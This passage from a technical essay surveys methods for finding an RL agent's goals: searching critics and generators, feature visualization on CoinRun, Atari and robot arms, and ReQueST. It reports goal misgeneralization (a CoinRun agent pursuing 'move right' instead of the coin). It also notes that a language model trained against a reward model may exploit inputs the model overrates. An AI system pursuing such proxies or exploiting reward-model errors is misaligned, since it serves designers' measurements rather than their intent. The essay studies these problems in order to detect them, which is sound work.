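None of this can explain a strange result for the CoinRun agents. Their training reward included no shaping, and once the reward and the policy are fixed, only one value function is correct, so a critic that differs from it is wrong. Langosco and colleagues normalized the rewards in training, so the critic's outputs may fall outside the range 0 to 10, but multiplying all values by the same positive number doesn't change which state has the highest value.

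Shaping matters when the designers used it in training, though if they kept a record of $\Phi$, it can be added back before searching. Shaping also matters when someone tries to infer a value function from behaviour alone. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for an agent that chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its advantage, even complete knowledge of the policy cannot rule out any amount of shaping in the reward. Observing such an agent therefore cannot show which state its value function ranks highest.

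For reward models, whether potential-based shaping can be detected depends on what people compared. If they compare only whole episodes, a potential that is the same in all starting states shifts every total equally and never affects a choice. Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons of this kind would not reveal the shaping. Comparisons between arbitrary fragments of episodes would, since a fragment can begin and end in states with different potentials. The one- or two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used are closer to this case. Neither kind of comparison constrains the reward for events that can't happen, and a search that leaves the training distribution may well reach such events.

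### The CoinRun critic with and without a coin

Langosco and colleagues ran the toy example's comparison on their real critic. They took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view, and averaged the critic's output for each stage. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

This looks like the toy critic with $(a,b)=(0,0.4)$. The coin had no visible effect at the end of the level either, which is evidence against the critic responding to coins only when they are next to a wall. Attribution on the same critic gave the end wall at least as much weight as the coin. These results are averages, so the coin might still matter in particular images. But a search through training frames would very likely have returned a coin beside a wall and suggested the wrong feature.

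Langosco and colleagues say that the critic has learned a proxy objective, "move to the wall". A more cautious reading is that the critic is just making a bad prediction when it assigns a high value to a wall without a coin. It was trained to predict reward, and in training the end wall always had a coin near it. Calling the high value a goal requires evidence that some part of the agent uses it to choose actions.

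### An end wall that the agent can run through

To test whether the actor pursues what the critic values, Langosco and colleagues changed the game to let the character pass through the end wall. In a typical episode, the critic's output was highest around time step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall. They reasoned that an actor with the same objective as the critic should stay at the wall, or return to it after passing through. Instead, the agent ran through the wall and kept going all 114 times it got there.

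They concluded that the actor's goal is to move right, whereas the critic's is to reach the wall, and they call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Even a perfect search of the critic would therefore be misleading about this agent, because it would show the character just in front of the wall, where the agent doesn't stay when it has a choice.

The agent's first step through the wall is only weak evidence that the actor and critic disagree. The agent earns no reward for standing in a high-valued state. In training, a high value next to the wall meant that running a little further right would earn 10 points, so running right was the correct response to that image. The agent's continuing right instead of turning back is stronger evidence, though the scene beyond the wall was new to both networks.

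A permeable wall also allows a move that was impossible in training. Skalse and colleagues show that a correct $Q$-function for the training levels is consistent with any reward for such a move. So even a perfect critic for those levels wouldn't determine whether going through the wall is good or bad.

A perfect critic would be misleading about this agent in a different way. If an actor always ran right and a critic correctly predicted its rewards on every level, the critic's output would be highest when the character was about to run into a coin, because the coin gives the reward. A search for the highest-valued state would then return one with a coin, even though the agent runs into coins only by accident. Langosco and colleagues similarly say that goal misgeneralization could occur even if the critic had learned the true value function.

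### Why actors and critics come apart

One reason for the mismatch is that choosing an action and predicting a return require different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) describes an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It accepts or rejects each part, earns more for correct decisions than for mistakes, and has to stop if it accepts a defective part. The agent can act well knowing only whether the current part is good, but predicting its return requires knowing how many parts are left. If correct decisions earn a positive reward, the highest-valued state is one with a long line of parts still to inspect, and a picture of that state would not show that the agent's job is to reject defective parts. An agent that had only the critic's ideal features couldn't do that job and would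 do best to reject everything.

Garcin and colleagues found a similar division in agents trained on Procgen. They gave the actor and critic separate image-processing networks and compared how much information each kept with how much a shared network kept. The actor's network kept 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, while the critic's kept 35% more. The actor's network kept 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken, while the critic's kept 48% less.

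The two networks still influenced each other. Information about value rose by 37% in the actor's network, although that network was not trained to predict value. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which affects which actions become more likely during training and therefore which situations the agent encounters.

The actor and critic share a network in the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues, which limits how far the two can specialize. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes how one of the two training objectives can dominate a shared network. If the critic's objective dominates, the shared features may be good for predicting value but poor for choosing actions. The critic may be inaccurate if the actor's objective dominates, which would make it a bad network to search.

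The actor and critic may not even be optimizing the same objective. In theory, an actor's updates should use the discount factor to give later time steps less weight. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, note that practitioners usually omit this weighting but still train the critic on discounted returns. With a discount factor of 0.999, a decision at step 500 should count about 0.61 times as much as one at the start, but in practice the two count equally. This difference seems too small to explain why an agent would run through a wall, though it could matter more with heavier discounting.

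The mismatch seen in agents trained with PPO also occurs in AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. Its network outputs move probabilities and a value, which guide a search through possible continuations. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check the network against the true value of every legal position. The program learned to play perfectly, yet many of its value estimates were wrong. In some positions the policy output chose the winning move while the value output predicted a loss.

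Grupen and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's training objective penalizes errors in the policy and errors in the value separately and has no term that makes the two agree. The program's search can hide the disagreement during play. They also found that the value errors were largest in positions rarely or never visited in training, and that the network made some of these errors with high confidence. Optimizing inputs for the highest value will therefore tend to pick out positions that the network overrates. Even a search restricted to legal positions could return a lost position that the network scores as a certain win.

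One can measure this disagreement before relying on a critic. Grupen and colleagues turned the value output into a second policy,

$$\pi_v(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{v(s'_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s'_b)}},$$

where $s'_a$ is the position after move $a$, and calculated how far the program's usual policy diverged from it. They then trained AlphaZero to choose some of its moves with $\pi_v$ and added rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped boards on which its value estimates were inconsistent. This reduced the divergence by up to 76% and the average value error by up to 55% across the games they tried. The same measurement would be possible for CoinRun with a copy of the game to simulate each action. One would have to magnify the differences first, because a single step towards a safe coin changes the value by only about 0.01.

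### Searching something other than the critic

If the critic can differ from the actor, searching the actor directly seems to have an advantage, because the actor's output has a clear meaning and directly affects behaviour. The search would show what triggers an action but not what the action is for. An agent might jump because there is a coin above it or a buzzsaw in front of it. How much the search reveals also depends on the action chosen. An agent that runs right through most of a level will give moving right a high probability in a great many images, so finding the image that maximizes this probability reveals little. An image that makes the agent turn back might be more interesting.

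Another possible target is the advantage of an action, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Shaping lowers $Q$ and $V$ by the same amount, so advantages don't change. Raileanu and Fergus argue that advantages should also depend less than values on how many steps remain. They trained an agent whose policy network predicted advantages while a separate network predicted value. During a Ninja level, the value estimate rose steadily but the advantage estimate showed no clear trend. The agent also did better than earlier methods on new Procgen levels. However, most PPO agents don't output an advantage estimate that a search could maximize.

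Large advantages may also fail to show goals. The advantage in any state averages to zero over the policy's own choices. If the agent facing the coin behind the buzzsaw jumps 70% of the time, always succeeds when it jumps and dies otherwise, the state's value is 6.93 and the value of jumping is 9.90, so jumping has an advantage of 2.97. In front of the unguarded coin, almost any action eventually leads to success, so all advantages are close to zero. A search for large advantages would thus favor states where the agent's choice matters and is often wrong, such as the one with the guarded coin, which had the lowest value of the three examples.

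In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for an estimate of value inside the actor. They reasoned that a policy network probably needs some internal measure of how good a state is to choose actions well. They trained PPO agents to play Pong against each other and mainly studied one whose actor and critic had separate networks. They then trained probes, which are small models used to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity.

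Dumas and colleagues trained one kind of probe without labels. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a state's value for one player should be minus its value for the other. They showed the network each situation from both sides and looked for a quantity that changed sign between the two views. They found the value in the critic, at least in the late layers, but in the actor they mostly found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching, which also swap when the players do.

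Probes trained on the critic's outputs found value-like information in the actor. This shows that the critic's estimate can be predicted from the actor's internal activity, but not that the actor uses that estimate to choose its moves. The critic was also a poor reference, since it rated most situations as about even until the ball had passed the player. Dumas and colleagues describe the work as an initial exploration and didn't measure the probes' accuracy. If someone found a value estimate that the actor relies on, it would be a better target for input optimization than the critic, but it would still combine reward with expectation. A reader of their post remarked that it may be impossible to model what a system wants without also modelling what it believes.

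Whichever network researchers search, they can test the goal that the picture suggests without using the critic. They write that goal as a reward function and measure how much of the reward the agent collects. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses this method on mouse-and-maze agents. For an agent suspected of heading for a corner, the proxy reward is one point the first time the mouse gets there. For another agent, it is one point for collecting a dish that usually comes with the cheese. Neither reward is used in training. An agent that collects little cheese but still earns the proxy reward is pursuing the proxy and hasn't just become incompetent. In CoinRun with a permeable wall, the agent would score low on a reward for staying next to the wall and high on a reward for moving right, whatever picture the critic produced.

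## Gradient ascent on the input image

The simplest way to search for an input that maximizes the value function is to let every number in the image change freely (12,288 of them in a CoinRun frame). Researchers have tried this on agents that play CoinRun and Atari games or control simulated robot arms. Most of the results were noise or clouds of colour.

### The steps of the search

With a value as the target, the update rule in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* becomes

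$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial V(x)}{\partial x}.$$

The gradient gives, for each number in the image, the rate at which the value would rise if that number rose slightly. One backward pass through the network produces all 12,288 rates, by the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights. The step size $\eta$ has to be small because the rates are accurate only near the current image.

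Practical versions add a few more steps. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, published theirs in full. They used it on agents that they had trained with PPO to move a robot arm to a red ball:

1. Fill a 64 by 64 colour image with random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Resize the image at random and shift it at random (this shift is the jitter).
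3. Blur it.
4. Compute the target output and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
5. Scale the gradient to length 1 and move the image a distance of 0.1 in that direction.
6. Raise any number below 0 to 0 and lower any number above 1 to 1.
7. Return to step 2, and stop after 20 rounds.

### What the regularizers are for

Steps 2 and 3 are there because plain gradient ascent works badly. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the usual result as an image full of noise and fine patterns that mean nothing to a person but activate the network strongly. After a long enough search, some of what the unit really detects tends to appear too, but the patterns dominate. Part of the cause seems to be that many layers in image networks skip pixels as they slide filters across the image, or pool neighbouring outputs into one. Both operations leave a checkerboard pattern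 in the gradient, and each update adds a little of it to the image.

Total variation and blurring both target these fine patterns. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, for example as

$$TV(x)=\sum_{i,j}(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2,$$

and the search subtracts some multiple of it from the value. A speckled image then pays a large penalty and a smooth one a small penalty. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect, since it weakens fine patterns more than broad ones. Neither method can distinguish a meaningless pattern from a sharp edge, so both also smudge the outlines of real objects. This is a serious drawback in a 64 by 64 image, where a coin is only a few pixels across.

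Jitter works differently. A pattern that raises the value only when it lines up exactly with the network's filters will stop working when the image shifts by a pixel or two, while a large shape will survive. With a random transformation $\tau$ at every step, the search in effect maximizes an average:

$$\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[V(\tau(x))\bigr]-\lambda\,TV(x).$$

At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. These transformations rely on an object meaning the same thing wherever it appears. This is roughly true of a dog in a photograph, but a CoinRun frame always has the character at its centre, so moving an object in the frame changes where it is relative to the character.

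Colours need a separate restraint because the search tends to push pixels towards extremes such as pure red or black. A penalty can discourage this, but Olah and colleagues instead changed the coordinates the search used, so that the three colour channels were no longer correlated. They also described the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and rescaled the waves to have equal energy. These changes alter the direction of steepest ascent but not the location of the peaks. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether they only speed up the search or also lead it to different peaks.

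### Clouds of colour in CoinRun

In 2020, a team of interpretability researchers tried gradient ascent on a CoinRun agent. They had trained it with PPO for about 2 billion time steps on the original version of the game, and it failed about one level in 200. Its network had five convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image.

The researchers maximized units in the first and third of these layers. For comparison, they did the same with the first layer and an intermediate layer of a much deeper classifier trained on photographs. The first-layer images were comparable. The classifier's intermediate layer also gave good images, but the third layer of the CoinRun network gave only featureless clouds of colour. The researchers then changed almost everything they could:

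- **Jitter.** They tried larger and smaller shifts. They considered rotation and resizing less suitable, because real CoinRun frames never appear rotated or resized.
- **Extreme colours.** They penalized strong activity in the first layer. This shrank the patch of extreme colour in the middle of the images but didn't otherwise help.
- **The target.** They tried a "caricature" objective, which looks for an image that exaggerates the network's response to a reference frame. They also maximized combinations of units instead of single ones.
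- **The training.** They retrained the agent on a version of the game with procedurally generated sprites (the small pictures that make up the scene). They added noise to the frames, both pixel by pixel and in larger patches, and experimented briefly with adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it.

None of this noticeably improved the images.

These searches targeted inner units rather than the value output, which the researchers studied by other methods. The experiment therefore doesn't show directly what a search for the maximal value would return. Its results make a clear picture unlikely, though, because the gradient of the value has to pass back through the same early layers to reach the pixels. The network did detect objects that a picture could have shown. Using real frames, the researchers found a combination of units in the third layer that responded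 strongly to coins.

### Atari games and robot arms

In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) ran gradient ascent on the input image of a deep Q-network (DQN) trained to play Atari games. A DQN estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. They tried total variation, blurring, jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping, but the search still produced fooling examples that looked nothing like the game. They concluded that the common techniques don't work directly on reinforcement learning agents, and they trained a generator to keep the search among plausible frames.

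Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had some success optimizing input pixels, mostly using jitter alone. They tested two agents on Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine. For a DQN, neither maximizing nor minimizing the action values gave a readable image. For Rainbow, a more elaborate variant of DQN, maximizing one output gave an image that seemed to show the submarine's location and the seabed.

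Rainbow divides the possible returns into ranges and estimates a probability for each, rather than estimating a single value. The image was optimized for an output that represents a low return, so it should show a situation in which the network predicts a poor result. But the submarine and the seabed also appear when the game is going well, so the image is readable but doesn't show what makes a situation bad. The search may have done better on Rainbow than on DQN because Rainbow's training resembles a classifier's, but the two agents differ in other ways too. Such and colleagues showed one run of each agent and described their visualizations as initial results.

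Dai and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they maximized the value output itself. They called the resulting images largely uninterpretable, although the colours were sometimes informative. For agents that controlled the Fetch robot arm and had trained with unchanging scenery, the images were dominated by red, the colour of the ball they were trained to reach. These agents' behaviour also suggests that they were looking for red. When the researchers added a red cube, the Fetch agents that also received readings from the arm's joints reached the ball in only 24% of tests, compared with over 99% when the added object was a blue ball.

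The colours were misleading for a second arm, called Jaco. The agents in question had only a camera and had also trained with unchanging scenery. A red cube cut their success rate from over 99% to 27%, whereas a blue ball cut it only to 72%, so they too seem to have been looking mainly for red. But the image that maximized the value was purple and green. Someone who saw only that image would probably not have guessed that the target was a red ball. (The success rates are averages over several training runs and each image comes from the best run, so the comparison is a rough one.)

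The search may also have been too short to produce anything clearer. Twenty steps of length 0.1 can move the image a distance of at most 2, while changing all 12,288 of its numbers by 0.1 would move it about 11. The agents also had a memory, which Dai and colleagues set to zero during the search, so the network evaluated the image without any history. In *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues regard memory as a main reason the method is hard to use on agents, and they optimize whole sequences from a generator instead.

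### Shortcuts that work only on real frames

The researchers who got the clouds of colour think the cause is that CoinRun requires so little visual ability. A network can recognize an object from a small configuration of pixels if nothing else in the game produces the same configuration. Training never tests this shortcut on images the game can't draw, so the network's behaviour on those images is unpredictable, and they make up almost all the images that gradient ascent can reach. Rupprecht and colleagues similarly blame the Atari failures on learned features that are too simple.

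Such shortcuts occasionally fail during ordinary play. The value output of the 2020 CoinRun network can be read as the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for time. It once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall, and the network mistook the shape for a coin.

If this explanation is right, gradient ascent should work better when nearly every possible input makes sense. *Using Part-based Representations for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports such a case, in which an agent balanced a pole using a short list of measurements instead of an image. The search started with every measurement at 0.5 and maximized the actor's probability of moving forward. The pole's angle rose to its maximum of 1. When the search maximized the probability of moving backward instead, the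 angle fell almost to zero. In most of the runs that started from random measurements, the measurements other than the angle barely changed. An agent balancing a pole should respond to the pole's angle, so gradient ascent can work on a reinforcement learning agent, at least on an actor with a handful of inputs.

The experiment with new sprites is harder to explain. If a narrow range of images caused the problem, more varied sprites and added noise should have helped, but they didn't. The researchers reply that simple shortcuts still solve the modified game. That may well be true, but it means nobody has yet confirmed the explanation by making the images better. They list the failure of gradient-based visualization as an open question, alongside their broader hypothesis that readable features depend on varied training.

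### Is a fooling example evidence of anything?

Fooling examples are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives a wrong answer. Many tiny changes can together have a large effect. Suppose that changing any one number in a CoinRun frame by 1 would change the value by only 0.001, and that the effects add up. Moving all 12,288 numbers by 0.05, each in the direction that raises the value, would then raise it by about 0.6. On a scale where 1 means certain success, this could make a poor position score as excellent without adding a coin or a wall to the image.

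Even when the search produces a fooling example, it has correctly found an image that the critic values highly. The critic's mistakes matter whenever something can exploit them. For example, a language model training against a reward model can write any text, so it may produce the strange inputs that the reward model overrates.

The CoinRun agent can only take actions such as running and jumping, and no sequence of them will make the game draw coloured noise, so the critic's score for such an image doesn't affect where the agent goes. The fooling example shows that the critic is unreliable outside the training distribution, but it isn't evidence that seeing coloured noise is one of the agent's goals.

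Some fooling examples can be identified from their scores alone. If the value function estimates a discounted probability of success, any score above 1 must be a mistake. This check can't detect mistaken scores below 1, and it doesn't apply to reward models, whose scores have no such upper limit.

### Newer methods for deeper networks

Pixel search has improved since 2020, at least for image classifiers. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the earlier method of searching over waves fails on large modern networks, because the resulting images contain far more fine detail than photographs do. Their solution was to fix the amount of detail in advance. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. They set the magnitudes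 $r$ to their averages over natural photographs and searched only over the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Bigl[f\bigl(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image and $f$ is the target output. There is no penalty weight $\lambda$ to tune, and fine noise can't build up beyond its usual level in photographs.

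Fel and colleagues tested whether other classifiers would recognize the class that an image was meant to show. For images made from one large network, the classifier VGG16 recognized 90% of the new images but only 20% of those made with the earlier method, which researchers had used for years. They also showed 174 people two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which copy would activate a given unit more. The new images helped people judge correctly, but the older ones made no significant difference compared with seeing no images.

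When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and noise that their method also uses, the target output rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the network's representations of the images became less like those of photographs. They also warn that showing a spurious feature may require an image with unnatural magnitudes. This matters when searching for a misgeneralized goal, because the proxy may be such a feature.

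No test of this method on CoinRun seems to have been published, and the method would need some changes. The magnitudes would have to come from CoinRun frames instead of photographs. The random crops cover about a quarter of the image on average, so they would often move the character away from the centre or cut it out. Even with the magnitudes fixed, about half of the image's 12,288 degrees of freedom would remain, which is probably plenty to exploit a pixel shortcut.

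Checking the result against other networks would also be harder. Two good classifiers agree on what a shark is, but two CoinRun agents trained from different seeds may have different goals. If only one gives an image a high value, the image could be a fooling example or a correct picture of a goal the other agent doesn't have.

More recent studies of Procgen agents have used other tools. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five kinds of agent on CoinRun by mapping which parts of the image they respond to and reconstructing images from a compressed code. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* edits a maze agent's internal activity and finds that adding a constant to one channel can completely redirect the agent.

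A new attempt at pixel search on CoinRun could use the network weights the 2020 team released instead of training an agent. The value output would be the obvious first target. Adversarial training, which was tested only briefly, also deserves a longer trial because Fel and colleagues note that networks that resist adversarial examples produce fewer of these fine patterns.

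## Optimizing inside a learned model of the environment

Rupprecht and colleagues trained a generator on the game's frames and searched over the generator's inputs instead of over pixels, to keep the search among images that the game could draw. The resulting images look like Atari screens, and some pointed to real flaws in the agents. Later work extended the search from single frames to sequences of play, which could in principle show a goal such as "move right". The weakness is that the generator learns from data what counts as plausible, so if the intended goal and the proxy always appear together in that data, they will usually appear together in the generated images too.

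### Training the generator

The generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder network compresses each frame into a short code, and its decoder network turns the code back into a frame. Here the code has 100 numbers, whereas an Atari frame at the agent's resolution has 7,056 pixels. Changing the code might move a submarine or add an enemy, but it will rarely produce random noise, because the decoder has only learned to draw frames from the game.

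To get training data, Rupprecht and colleagues let the finished agent play, with a random action about one time in ten, and collected 10,000 frames. They kept the agent's weights fixed and trained the generator to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\mathcal{L}_p(s)+\eta\,\mathcal{L}_a(s)+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(s),\mathcal{N}(0,I)\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the encoder and the weights are $\eta=0.001$ and $\kappa=0.0001$.

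The term $\mathcal{L}_p$ measures how far the reconstructed frame $\hat{s}$ is from the original $s$. An ordinary VAE gives all pixels equal weight, so it can lose the ball in Pong at almost no cost. Rupprecht and colleagues instead weighted each pixel by how strongly it affects the agent's output $\pi$:

$$\mathcal{L}_p(s)=\sum_i w_i(\hat{s}_i-s_i)^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{|\partial\pi/\partial s_i|}{\sum_j|\partial\pi/\partial s_j|}.$$

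In Seaquest, most of the weight fell on the player's submarine and on nearby enemies.

The second term, $\mathcal{L}_a(s)=\lVert A(s)-A(\hat{s})\rVert^2$, compares the agent's outputs $A$ on the two frames. It penalizes reconstructions that look right to a person but would change what the agent does. The last term keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian distribution. After training, a random code drawn from that distribution should produce a plausible frame, so the search can start from one.

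Rupprecht and colleagues tested the generator by letting agents play while they received only reconstructed frames. A perfect generator would leave the score unchanged. These are average scores over 20 runs:

| What the agent saw | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Frames from a plain VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Frames from a generator with weighted reconstruction only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
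| Frames from a generator with the full loss | 14 | 109 | 31 |

The plain VAE made a winning Pong agent lose, and the full loss restored its score completely. In Q*bert, the agent lost about half its score even with the full loss. The Q*bert generator must be dropping or distorting something the agent needs, and a search through that generator can't show this detail, however much the agent values it.

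### Searching for good, bad and critical states

Once the generator is ready, the search minimizes an energy

$$E(x)=T\bigl(\pi(g(x,z))\bigr)+\alpha R(x).$$

Here $x$ contains a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$ for each of the 100 code numbers, $z$ is random noise, and $g$ is the decoder. The target $T$ expresses what kind of state to look for. The regularizer $R$ measures the distance from the standard Gaussian,

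$$R(x)=\tfrac12\sum_j\bigl(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\ln\sigma_j^2-1\bigr),$$

and $\alpha$ determines how closely the search stays to typical codes. $R$ is zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1, and it grows without limit as a spread shrinks to zero. This makes it costly to settle on one exact code that happens to exploit a quirk of the agent. If the noise changes from step to step, nearby codes have to score well too, much as jitter requires of shifted images in pixel search.

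Fooling examples are still possible, because the agreement term $\mathcal{L}_a$ applied only to reconstructions of real frames and doesn't guarantee that the agent responds sensibly to newly synthesized frames.

Most of the agents were deep Q-networks, with a value $q_i$ for each action. To build their targets, Rupprecht and colleagues used a smooth version of the maximum,

$$M(q)=\frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}},$$

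which approaches the largest $q_i$ as $\beta$ grows. Making $M(q)$ small finds states where even the best action has a low value. For high-value states, they aimed to make the smooth minimum $-M(-q)$ large, so that even the worst action has a high value. They also looked for states with a large gap between the maximum and the minimum, where the choice of action matters most. Another option was to maximize the value of a single action, such as moving left.

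The high-value images showed the agent scoring a point in Pong and overtaking an opponent in the racing game Enduro. The low-value images included a submarine out of oxygen in Seaquest and a screen without enemies in Kung Fu Master, which offers no points even though it isn't dangerous. The search for a large gap returned a Kung Fu Master scene with enemies on both sides, where the order of attack is critical.

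The high-value target favours states in which the agent can hardly go wrong, so its images partly reflect how safe a state is. They also reflect mainly near-term rewards. These agents used a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward 50 steps away counts for less than 8% of its full value, and a goal that takes much longer to reach would barely affect the images.

A clear image isn't evidence that the agent has learned anything, because the generator makes images realistic however well the agent plays. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method produced reasonable images even though the Q-network never learned a meaningful policy.

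### Suffocating submarines and missing pedestrians

In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface for air from time to time. When Rupprecht and colleagues maximized the value of each action in turn, many of the images showed a nearly empty oxygen meter. This made sense for the action "up", but it happened for all the other actions too. They concluded that the agent hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen was low. They then watched it play and found that it mostly died by suffocation, not by hitting enemies.

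The agent's play confirms the flaw, but it is less clear how much the images helped reveal it. An agent that often suffocates produces many low-oxygen frames, and a generator trained on those frames may produce low-oxygen images whatever the search maximizes. Counting the low-oxygen images among random samples from the generator would have shown whether the search made them more common. Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw could have been found by going through the 10,000 training frames, though looking at a handful of images is much easier.

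The oxygen flaw also doesn't look like a misgeneralized goal. The search for low-value states returned a submarine out of oxygen, so the network seems to have predicted the bad outcome without learning which action would prevent it.

The researchers also built a driving simulator, where one agent learned to drive fast while avoiding pedestrians. The images that maximized its braking mostly contained people and moving cars, but one showed an empty road, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent braked unnecessarily.

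The researchers trained another agent among pedestrians who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then generated 16 images in which this agent expected a low return. The images contained other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent hadn't learned how serious such a collision would be. When they moved it to an environment where pedestrians crossed while looking at their phones, it ran people over.

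The test with distracted pedestrians established the flaw they had predicted, but the missing collisions were weak evidence for it. The generator learns from frames of the agent's own driving, and with careful pedestrians few of those frames would show a person right in front of a moving car. It would therefore rarely produce an image of an imminent collision, even for an agent that gave collisions a very low value. There were also only 16 images. If 17% of all low-value images showed an imminent collision, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 16 did.

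### Are the generated states new?

If a generator only reproduced its training frames, searching its outputs would find nothing that searching those frames would not. To check whether theirs did more, Rupprecht and colleagues compared generated driving scenes with the closest frames in the training set, counting a pixel as different if its value differed by at least 25%. In 73% of the generated scenes, more than 20% of the pixels differed from the closest training frame, and in 16% of the scenes, more than 30% did. On average, 25% of the pixels differed, although the road, buildings and sky were laid out similarly in all the scenes.

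The generator is clearly not just copying training frames, but moving a car slightly also changes many pixels, so the measure doesn't show whether the generator can produce new combinations of objects. In a Seaquest example, the training frame that scored most similarly to a generated one showed the submarine in a similar situation with the enemies in different places. To expose a proxy goal, the generator would have to do something harder, such as drawing the end wall of a CoinRun level without the coin that was next to it in every training frame.

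### Sequences of CoinRun play

An agent can use its surroundings as a kind of memory, in addition to any memory in its network. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft on interpreting a CoinRun agent, gives the example of an agent that presses a light switch. The agent's earlier action affects its later observations, but the effect passes through the room instead of the network. A game's code usually provides no gradients for such effects, so one can't trace them back as one can trace signals through a network.

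Chiswick and colleagues dealt with this by training a generator that produces whole sequences of CoinRun play. The draft describes how such a generator works. Its decoder contains the trained agent, with frozen weights, and a second network that simulates the game. The code $z$ determines how the sequence starts. The agent then chooses an action, the simulator produces the next frame, the agent responds to that frame, and so on. Every step is differentiable, so the search can calculate how a change to $z$ would affect the agent's value estimates throughout the sequence. In simplified form, a search for a high-value sequence looks like this:

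$$z^{*}=\arg\max_z\sum_t V(s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=D(s_t,a_t),\quad a_t=\pi(s_t),$$

where $D$ is the simulator.

Chiswick and colleagues optimized sequences for high value and for low value. They also searched for sequences in which the value rises or falls, by maximizing or minimizing the difference between the value in the second half and the value in the first. An advantage over maximizing the value itself is that a background that raises the estimate by the same amount throughout a sequence cancels out of the difference, so the search doesn't select for it.

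Their slides show sample sequences and curves of the value during the search. The draft describes searching for sudden drops in value and for unusual actions, such as consistently moving backwards. Neither reports what the agent's goal appears to be. The draft does report that most of the agent's hidden neurons were hard to interpret, even from sequences that maximized their activity, but that groups of neurons that tend to be active together gave more meaningful results.

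In another experiment, the researchers altered the agent's internal activity inside the simulation. Whenever the activity moved in the direction that represented a buzzsaw, they moved it in the direction for a box instead. The agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often, though the draft gives no figures. The experiment tested how the agent represents hazards, not what it pursues.

The simulator simplified the game by using plain black backgrounds and an agent that always took its most likely action, which excludes rarer behaviour. In some samples, it also wrongly continued play after the character reached the coin. This error could mislead a search for drops in the critic's value estimate. The estimate should be high just before the coin and much lower once the character is back in the middle of a level, so the search might return a success followed by a false restart instead of a failure.

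A simulator trained on ordinary levels would put the coin at the end of the run, so a sequence showing the character moving right would not distinguish "move right" from "get the coin". Distinguishing them would require a sequence in which the character passes a coin and keeps going, or turns back for one.

The draft proposes looking for states that the agent values highly but people consider bad, then retraining the agent inside the simulation to avoid them.

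### Showing the results to a person

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced an earlier, similar method for reward models, called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). ReQueST synthesizes trajectories that would be informative for a reward model, and a person then labels them so that the model can be corrected before any agent acts on it.

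ReQueST starts with a generative model of the environment, which estimates the probability $p(\tau)$ of a trajectory $\tau$. It then searches for

$$\tau^{*}=\arg\max_\tau\;\bigl[J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)\bigr].$$

This is the same kind of search as before, with improbable trajectories paying a penalty. The method uses four versions of $J$:

- **High predicted reward**, to catch cases where the model wrongly gives a high reward.
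- **Low predicted reward**, to collect examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary play.
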